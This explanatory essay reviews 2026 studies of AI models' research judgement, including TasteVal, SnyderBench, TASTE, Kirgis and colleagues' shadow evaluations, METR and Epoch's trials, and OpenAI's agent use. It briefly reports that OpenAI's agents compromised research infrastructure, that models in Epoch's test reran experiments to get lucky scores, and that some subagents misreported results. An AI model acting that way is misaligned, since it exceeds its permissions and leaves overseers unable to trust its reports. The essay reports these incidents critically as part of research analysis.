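Models choose experiments best when a fast, reliable score shows whether each one helped. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Each attempt has a clear result, so the model can discard bad ideas quickly. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

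The same condition helped the Claude models in Anthropic's project on weak supervision. People had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the models could search for whatever raised the score. The models closed far more of the gap than two researchers did, though over many more hours.

But a clear score isn't enough. The models in Epoch's test had a strong baseline to beat and 75 times as much compute as TasteVal allows, and they still failed. The age of the models can't explain the difference either, because Fable 5.1 did about as well as the best experts in TasteVal but fell short of SDPO in Epoch's test, even though it had apparently memorised SDPO.

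A better explanation is that TasteVal's tasks reward good combinations of existing methods, while Epoch's required a new method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it gave several models an AI research task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

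That still doesn't show that models are worse than most researchers at inventing methods. The 24 experts in TasteVal invented nothing either, and SDPO is one successful project chosen from many. To compare them fairly, one would give a group of ordinary researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours, without telling them about SDPO, and count how many invented an equally good method.

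## Choosing which question is worth pursuing

Every participant in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test, received a problem with a score attached. A researcher who picks the problem has no such score and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Tests of this choice therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Researchers have tried experts' opinions, journals' decisions, citation counts and later papers by other people, and each rewards something slightly different.

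### A political scientist's best questions

SnyderBench, which Hall and Myers published in November 2026, grades the choice of question separately from the design of the study. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder as examples of good work. Snyder is a leading political economist and was once Hall's adviser.

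Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well, and others were AI models. They answered two questions about each pair:

- Which design would more convincingly answer its own research question?
- If nobody knew either answer yet, which study would add more to our understanding of something that matters in American politics?

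A proposal can easily have a good design but ask a less important question, or the reverse. Suppose one study asks whether the colour of the ballot paper affects turnout, and uses counties that drew their colours by lot. Another asks whether donations change how legislators vote, and compares legislators who received a lot of money with those who received little. Most people would rather know about the donations, but the ballot study has the better design, because the lottery rules out other explanations, whereas donors may give to legislators who already agree with them.

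Models released before 2026 were mostly poor at design. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Almost every model released from January 2026 onward beat Snyder, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or an arbitrary rule decided who was affected. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons. Anthropic's newest models also won most of their design comparisons, though slightly less often than OpenAI's.

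Models improved much less at choosing which question to pursue. 杨 reports that no model released before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and that no OpenAI model has done so since. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some weaker models. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model clearly above Snyder's level.

Part of this contrast may come from the choice of Snyder's papers. They were highly cited, and papers usually attract citations because their questions matter. Many were decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. So the papers set a high bar for questions and a lower one for designs. Suppose a model's questions were as good as Snyder's over his whole career, but the test used only the best tenth of his. The model would win about 5% of the comparisons, or 25% if the test used his best half. A score below 50% means that a model's typical question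 is worse than Snyder's famous ones, and the same is probably true of most political scientists' typical questions.

A more basic problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a question in political science important, or that there may be nothing definite to learn, perhaps because people value a question partly for having come from a person. A preference for human authors is a poor explanation for the results of a blind test, since graders can't reward a human author they can't identify.

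Graders can disagree often even when some questions really are better than others. If two graders each pick the better question 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. That is close to the 50% expected from chance, but the average of many such graders would still favour the better questions. If the grades were pure noise, every model would win about half of its comparisons. When some models lose consistently, the graders must share some preference, though it could be a preference of the AI graders.

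### Getting experts to agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) dealt with expert disagreement by finding cases where experts agree and testing models only on those. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Each prompt described a worry that might motivate a project. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

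Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from the other discussion pair.

| Judgements included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark: strong confidence after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 77% |

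Discussion helped only when the researcher ended up strongly confident, which suggests that talking resolved some disagreements and left people less sure about others. Some of the resolved disagreements were trivial, such as when one person had misread the proposal. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and no proposal appears in more than ten of them. The 77% is an estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

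This figure is an agreement ceiling, the rate at which human experts agree with a test's own labels. It limits what a high score can mean. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, every researcher spots it with the same probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 77% when q is about 0.87. A judge who was always right would therefore match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that scored 100% would be reproducing one researcher's mistakes.

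No model came near the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. On the assumptions above, a score of 60% corresponds to identifying the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the researchers. Every other frontier model scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents at the time.

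Some of the errors had little to do with judging research. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with proposals from different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. When the researchers removed the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

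Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Some of the improvement might come from models following the instructions more carefully, which wouldn't make them better judges of research. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

*TASTE* is also a narrow test. One model wrote all the proposals, so the researchers may have been choosing between fairly similar ideas. Nobody carried out the projects, so the labels record only which proposal a confident researcher preferred, and a rejected one might have led to the better paper.

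### What journals and citations reward

Journal editors act on their opinions of research when they decide what to publish. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used these past decisions as the answer key in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that contained the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. A judge then had to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. Each tier supplied the same number of articles, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

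In management research, the one field where Gong and colleagues recruited human judges, the test had 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models from March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and editorial board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past journal decisions | 59.2% |

The best trained model was a version of Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It learned from 4,479 pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published it. Similar models did well in seven other social sciences. The best model in each field scored between 55% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Longer reasoning did not help untrained models here, although it helped Fable 5 with safety proposals. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate with high reasoning effort than with reasoning switched off.

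The scores depend partly on how strict a judge is. Suppose a judge ranks the pitches perfectly but places each one a tier too low, except those already at the bottom. Only the bottom tier comes out right, so the judge scores 25%, the same as guessing. An equally good judge who was one tier too generous would also score 25%. The frontier models leaned towards favourable ratings and crowded their answers into the middle tiers. Training on thousands of labelled examples teaches a model how to use the scale, and the editors and untrained models had no such practice.

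Journal tiers are also an imperfect guide to the value of a question. The editors who accepted these articles had read the methods and results, which the pitches leave out. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a stand-in for how a field evaluates work, not for its true quality. A model trained this way may learn which topics and theories editors at leading journals prefer. That would help an editor sort a thousand submissions. It could mislead a researcher with an unusual question, since the training data contain few examples of questions that a field did not yet value.

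Citations have a similar weakness, and models were no better at predicting them in an early trial on 38 papers about reinforcement learning for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and the resulting rankings correlated only weakly with how quickly each paper gathered citations over its first 15 months. Gemini's correlation rose to about 0.5 when it could read the full introductions and methods. But introductions often discuss how well a method worked, which nobody knows when choosing a project. The trial also had no human baseline, so experts might have found the citations just as hard to predict.

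### Asking the people who wrote the papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one set out to solve, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. Each preprint's author then rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue each one. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

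Bao and colleagues gave AI judges the same rubric and scale as the scientists, but the two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, never above 0.35 on any measure. The AI judges' main fault was leniency, as they placed nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, whereas scientists rated weak ideas harshly. They also rated hypotheses written by AI as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and human ones 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a difference.

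Leniency matters because scientists ask AI for advice on research ideas, and a model that approves of almost every idea is little help in deciding which to drop. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

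Training on the scientists' ratings helped a great deal. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs, in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis above another, and trained a medium-sized model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score s. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players, the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is

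P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If hypothesis A scores one point higher than hypothesis B, the model predicts a 73% chance that the scientist prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences, and pushes the scores of two hypotheses further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more. The trained model beat the best existing judges by up to 27% and matched the scientists' preferences more often than human reviewers agreed with each other.

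This agrees with the result for journals. In both studies, a fairly small model trained on human decisions predicted those decisions better than much larger general models did, and apparently better than other experts could. The trained models are good at predicting what scientists will approve of, but scientists' approval is biased. Bao and colleagues found that authors were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and that a hypothesis's chance of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, even those they rated as highly as their junior colleagues did. A laboratory that used such a model to set its agenda might end up with sensible but safe projects.

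### Ideas that look good on paper

A researcher also has to come up with ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested whether models can do this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers rated the models' ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas from both models and experts. The scores of the models' ideas then fell further than those of the human ideas, which removed much of the models' initial advantage.

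A written idea can seem original because nobody has tried it, and sometimes there is a good reason nobody has. Whoever carries it out discovers that the data don't exist or that a simpler method works just as well. Human experts seem to notice more of these problems before they propose something. SnyderBench's graders judged proposals only on paper, so some of the designs that beat Snyder's might do worse once somebody tried to obtain the records they need.

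The models in these studies are now old, but newer models still propose different kinds of ideas than people do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted all the ideas, human and AI, by the reason for the study and the type of method.

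| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason is to connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Replacing a faulty part of an existing method was the main operation in 9% of human ideas, but in fewer than 1% of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely. For the same paper, those two models' ideas were also more like each other than like the human idea. Letting a model think for longer made its ideas less like people's. With thinking switched on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that set out to connect separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

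The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. If you hand someone six papers and ask for gaps across them, connecting the papers is the obvious response. The human authors had also read many other papers and had their own failed experiments to learn from. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts and longer summaries, but every version began with a handful of papers. When Bao and colleagues gave models a single puzzle instead, reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors'.

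Hypotheses that an expected effect doesn't exist were even rarer among the models' proposals. Only 0.8% of human authors' papers made such a hypothesis, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human author had made one, no model proposed anything similar. These hypotheses can be very valuable. If every hospital gives a drug because doctors assume it works, a study hypothesizing that it doesn't could change more than another study of the best dose.

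### Finding a problem or finding an approach

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ideas with what a whole research community did next. The researchers gave agents access to the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers checked how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals. They used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level, because papers on the same topic often overlap. On average, the models' overlap with the 2026 papers was 26% of the human level for cited literature and 18% for ideas.

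A proposal that matches no later paper could still be an excellent idea that everyone else missed. To check, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was widest for expected success, with 71 for the papers and 50 for the proposals. The proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, which is decent evidence that most of them were not overlooked opportunities.

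The comparison still favours the people, because ideas that failed usually don't become papers, while nobody had tested the proposals to remove those that fail. The review also wasn't very blind in practice, as reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. The six models were mostly small or fast ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

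Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a direction into a concrete approach, not finding the direction. That would nearly reverse the result of SnyderBench, where models were good at designing studies and poor at choosing questions. Their evidence is that proposals matched human papers on the problem far more often than on the approach. But human papers also match each other far more often on the problem, because a problem is less specific than an approach. The results look different when we divide each model's matches by the human level, as shown below for two models that received no assigned topic.

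| Area | Llama 4 Scout, problems | Llama 4 Scout, approaches | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, problems | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 25% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Code generation | 27% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| World models (which predict how an environment changes) | 16% | 17% | 12% | 4% |
| Automated research | 36% | 75% | 11% | 6% |

Relative to people, Llama was usually no worse at finding approaches than at finding problems. DeepSeek was further below people on approaches than on problems in three of the four areas, but it was so far below them on problems that it can hardly have mastered finding those either.

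The models covered a research community's directions well only when they had help. In automated research, the 2026 papers addressed 200 different tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents wrote as many proposals as there were papers, but these addressed only 36 tasks when each agent chose freely. They addressed 192 when the researchers' software assigned each agent a topic and let it read earlier agents' proposals.

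## Open-ended projects from start to finish

Each decision in a project limits the later ones, so an agent can make mostly sensible choices and still produce nothing worth publishing. Tests of single decisions miss this because someone else has already set up the situation in which the agent decides.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes the "shadow evaluations" that Kirgis and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and that paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or looked it up, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

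The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference for blind review, but acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was how to build a detector that warns, without access to the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. People chose both questions, and the agents made all the other major decisions.

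Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The agents each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, additional computing time for experiments, and access to the web. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. Their ability to fix these problems surprised the team, because nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before seeing the results that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

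The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

### What the authors objected to

The personality agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) but had no principled reason for choosing them. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting how many of the model's words were on a list of words typical of that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will probably write "wonderful" more often even if nothing deeper has changed. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure potentially circular. He was more interested in a side result, in which a model picked up the style of a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour.

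The detector agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he added that the signals it tried don't work in his experience either. The agent was apparently right about those signals, but it was mistaken to generalise from a few failures to all such signals.

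Both agents settled on a direction early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed its approach again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues also criticise the agents for rejecting ideas after tests that were too small. Suppose an idea works, but a small test has only a 30% chance of showing it. An agent that drops the idea after one failed test will wrongly drop it 70% of the time. If it drops the idea only after three independent tests fail, that falls to 34% (0.7³). The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so each mistaken rejection would have left them with a weaker one.

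Separate subagents, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed the agents' work, and the agents could also use outside AI reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds of review, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave serious and minor flaws similar weight, and trusted the most lenient outside tool too much.

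Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could one day supply the reward for reinforcement learning on research. They also point out that both papers were bad, so the reviews don't show whether the AI reviewer would recognise a good paper or simply reject everything.

The agents also managed their budgets badly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, even though they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to use what remained. When the researchers reran the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a larger test of the best one.

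These agents gave up attractive claims when the results went against them, so dishonesty wasn't the problem. A few subagents misreported results, but the main agent caught them each time. The models in Epoch's test of training methods, by contrast, repeated runs to get a lucky score.

### How far two cases go

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written both papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in a side comment he would have left out of a formal review, that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". Only a reviewer who had written a paper on the question could have made that complaint. But the circular measure and the general conclusion drawn from a few failures would be faults no matter who reviewed the papers.

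The rules of the test may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result, because each agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had no good answer. A bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarises the study for a general audience. A reader commented that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. The rerun in Codex produced many of the same failures, so OpenClaw probably doesn't fully explain them. But the rerun was a single run on one question, with less effort spent on adapting the scaffold.

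The study's coauthors disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent can't use feedback productively when it contradicts its early conclusions. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. It published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check its interpretation.

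More importantly, the study had no people working under the same limits. The original researchers had months, and a skilled researcher new to the question might not have written an acceptable paper in six days either. The study therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a top conference's standard, but not that they did worse than people would have. More time probably wouldn't have made these papers acceptable, though, because the agents stopped looking for new approaches with days left.

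### Designing tests and rating arguments

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement alongside the time horizons in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing and be hard to cheat on. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments may come from a collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

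Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two results for the design task that seem to conflict. METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR calls the level reached by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of quality. A sound evaluation might still be useless to METR because METR already has a similar one or running it would cost too much. The article doesn't define the bar, so this is only a likely reading. If it is right, models improved noticeably within a year but had not yet produced a design that METR wanted. It would help to know how many designs by METR's own staff are useful, since people presumably discard most of their early ideas too.

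METR (2026) had noticed a related weakness in June. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had tested could complete. Its mistakes on these tasks included misreading subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

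### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October on the rubric they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

In Hong's November trial, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. General benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in this work. Epoch's tasks mix execution with judgement, so we can't tell from the 17-point difference which of the two the benchmarks are missing.

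No model met the employee standard on any task, but a model can miss that standard while meeting most of a task's requirements. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. If the chance rises to 98% per requirement, it will meet all 20 about two-thirds of the time. A model could therefore improve a great deal without completing any task acceptably, then start passing many of them within a short period.

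Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models still fail the remaining tasks, so a score of zero is little guide to the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

The specific mistakes are more informative. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. A person who looked at the empty answers would probably have fixed this simple technical error in minutes. GPT-6 Astra trusted the result and falsely concluded that the failures were a key finding about what the models could do.

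Models were also better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could run, the opposite of the pattern in SnyderBench.

In November's research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may partly explain why they relied on first attempts, because an agent that overrates its draft has little reason to write another. It is also a bigger problem in long projects, since an agent working alone for a week has to review its own work many times before anyone else sees it.

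### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The minimal share of high-level planning in the agents' output is a poor measure of how much planning OpenAI delegates, because it is measured in tokens. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-token plan that determines a month's work, then 400,000 tokens of code to carry it out. The plan is about 0.5% of the output, but every later choice depends on it. Human researchers also write far more code and notes than decisions about priorities, so the share would be small even if agents made many of those decisions. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

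Agents needed help even with well-defined work. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that made up for a failure of execution, such as correcting a file path, from those that supplied judgement, such as telling the agent to abandon its approach.

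What people delegate also depends on their habits. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Some of this difference comes from their jobs, since OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. But colleagues at the same company presumably have access to much the same agents, so the agents' abilities alone can't explain a more than tenfold difference. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly.

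Policy matters too. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants to automate research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Leaving such a decision to the agents would be reckless, even if their judgement were excellent, because they were the reason for the pause.

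### Sorting the failures

The studies by Kirgis, METR and Epoch describe about sixteen kinds of failure. In the table, a failure counts as execution if the agent didn't follow a clear instruction or meet a clear technical standard, and as judgement if it chose badly what to pursue, what to trust or when to stop.

| Failure | Reported by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules on paper length and exploration time | Kirgis and colleagues | Execution |
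| Misreading subtle instructions | METR | Execution |
| Setting an output limit too low | Hong and colleagues | Execution |
| Dropping ideas after small tests | Kirgis and colleagues | Judgement |
| Staying with an unpromising approach | Kirgis and colleagues | Judgement |
| Choosing poor measures of success | METR | Judgement |
| Reporting a set-up error as a finding | Hong and colleagues | Judgement |
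| Relying on the first attempt | Hong | Judgement |
| Missing the key findings | Hong | Judgement |
| Adding caveats instead of fixing the design | Kirgis and colleagues | Unclear |
| Using too little of a budget, or using it up too soon | Kirgis and colleagues | Unclear |
| Writing papers that obscure the main point | Kirgis and colleagues | Unclear |
| Designing evaluations that nobody wants to use | Newsroom America | Unclear |
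| Rating philosophical arguments less well than people | Newsroom America | Unclear |
| Reusing existing ideas | Hong | Unclear |
| Preferring its own output to better work | Hong | Unclear |

Seven of the sixteen don't fit clearly into either kind. An agent that reuses old ideas may be unable to think of new ones, or it may have thought of some and chosen the safer option. An agent that leaves half its money unspent has divided its resources badly, but it has also ignored encouragement to spend the rest. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't know how much they can do in an hour. Rating arguments is judgement in the everyday sense, but it doesn't involve choosing a goal or deciding when to stop.

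The table counts kinds of failure, not how many times each happened, so six failures of judgement against three of execution don't mean that judgement fails twice as often. Someone else might also divide the kinds differently. Agents also repair many of their execution errors before anyone grades the work. When the detector agent's rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. Its decision to stop looking for new approaches produced no error message, so the mistake remained in the final paper for the reviewers to find.

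## Why judgement might lag behind execution

The most common explanation for a gap between execution and judgement concerns how companies train their models. It has three premises:

1. Recent progress comes largely from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.
2. Strategic decisions have slow, noisy or disputed results, so they make poor training tasks.
3. Skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over only partly to strategic decisions.

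If all three are true, training should improve execution faster than judgement. That wouldn't by itself make AI judgement worse than people's, because people also have to learn strategy from slow and noisy results.

### Practice that a program can mark

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that to practise a task, an AI system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. A coding problem with tests meets all three conditions. Willison also quotes Karpathy's view that most of the progress of 2025 came from much longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size as before. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise attribute major gains to extra computing power for reinforcement learning.

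These are informed opinions, not measurements, and they describe 2025 better than 2026. Some evidence also suggests that the reward doesn't have to come from checking answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training algorithm the same and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. In some runs, a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems. In others, a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences among responses, scored whole responses without seeing a correct answer.

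| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat improved the model's mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did, though it helped less with the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. Their experiment shows that another kind of training can produce such gains in a small model, but not which kind produced them in the largest models, so the premise about recent progress remains plausible.

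### Results that come late

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay introducing a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, compares strategy with algorithmic trading. Financial firms quickly handed trading decisions to machines once they had a trusted measure showing that the machines did better. In strategy, feedback is slower, it is harder to tell what caused a result, and the objective is less clear.

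Noise alone can make learning very slow. Suppose one way of choosing new products succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. A company would need results from roughly 390 products chosen each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Few companies launch that many products, and each result may take years, whereas a model learning to code can make 390 attempts in an afternoon.

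The special issue also contains a debate with the same title, by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). In it, the strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar accepts that strategy is hard to verify but thinks researchers can change that. He proposes tests such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's announcements, or how a product launch will turn out. One study in the issue already does something similar. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, it found that machine learning models trained on past data could predict the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision makers.

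Such tests give quick results by measuring an early sign of the final outcome instead of the outcome itself. The share price after an acquisition reflects what investors expect, and a model trained on it might learn to recommend popular deals that later fail. Games and business simulators also provide quick feedback, but only by fixing the goal or leaving out much of the real world. The premise that results come slowly therefore holds for most large decisions, though less firmly for the forecasts behind them.

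### How much carries over

The table above gives a rough measure of how far skill carries over. Training on mathematics with checked answers produced 45% of the improvement that chat training produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. More training on checkable questions didn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many such questions from a wider range of subjects, scored about the same on both tests.

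However, conversation quality is a poor proxy for strategic judgement. A language model also graded the conversations, and if it scored responses similarly to the reward model, the test was biased towards chat training.

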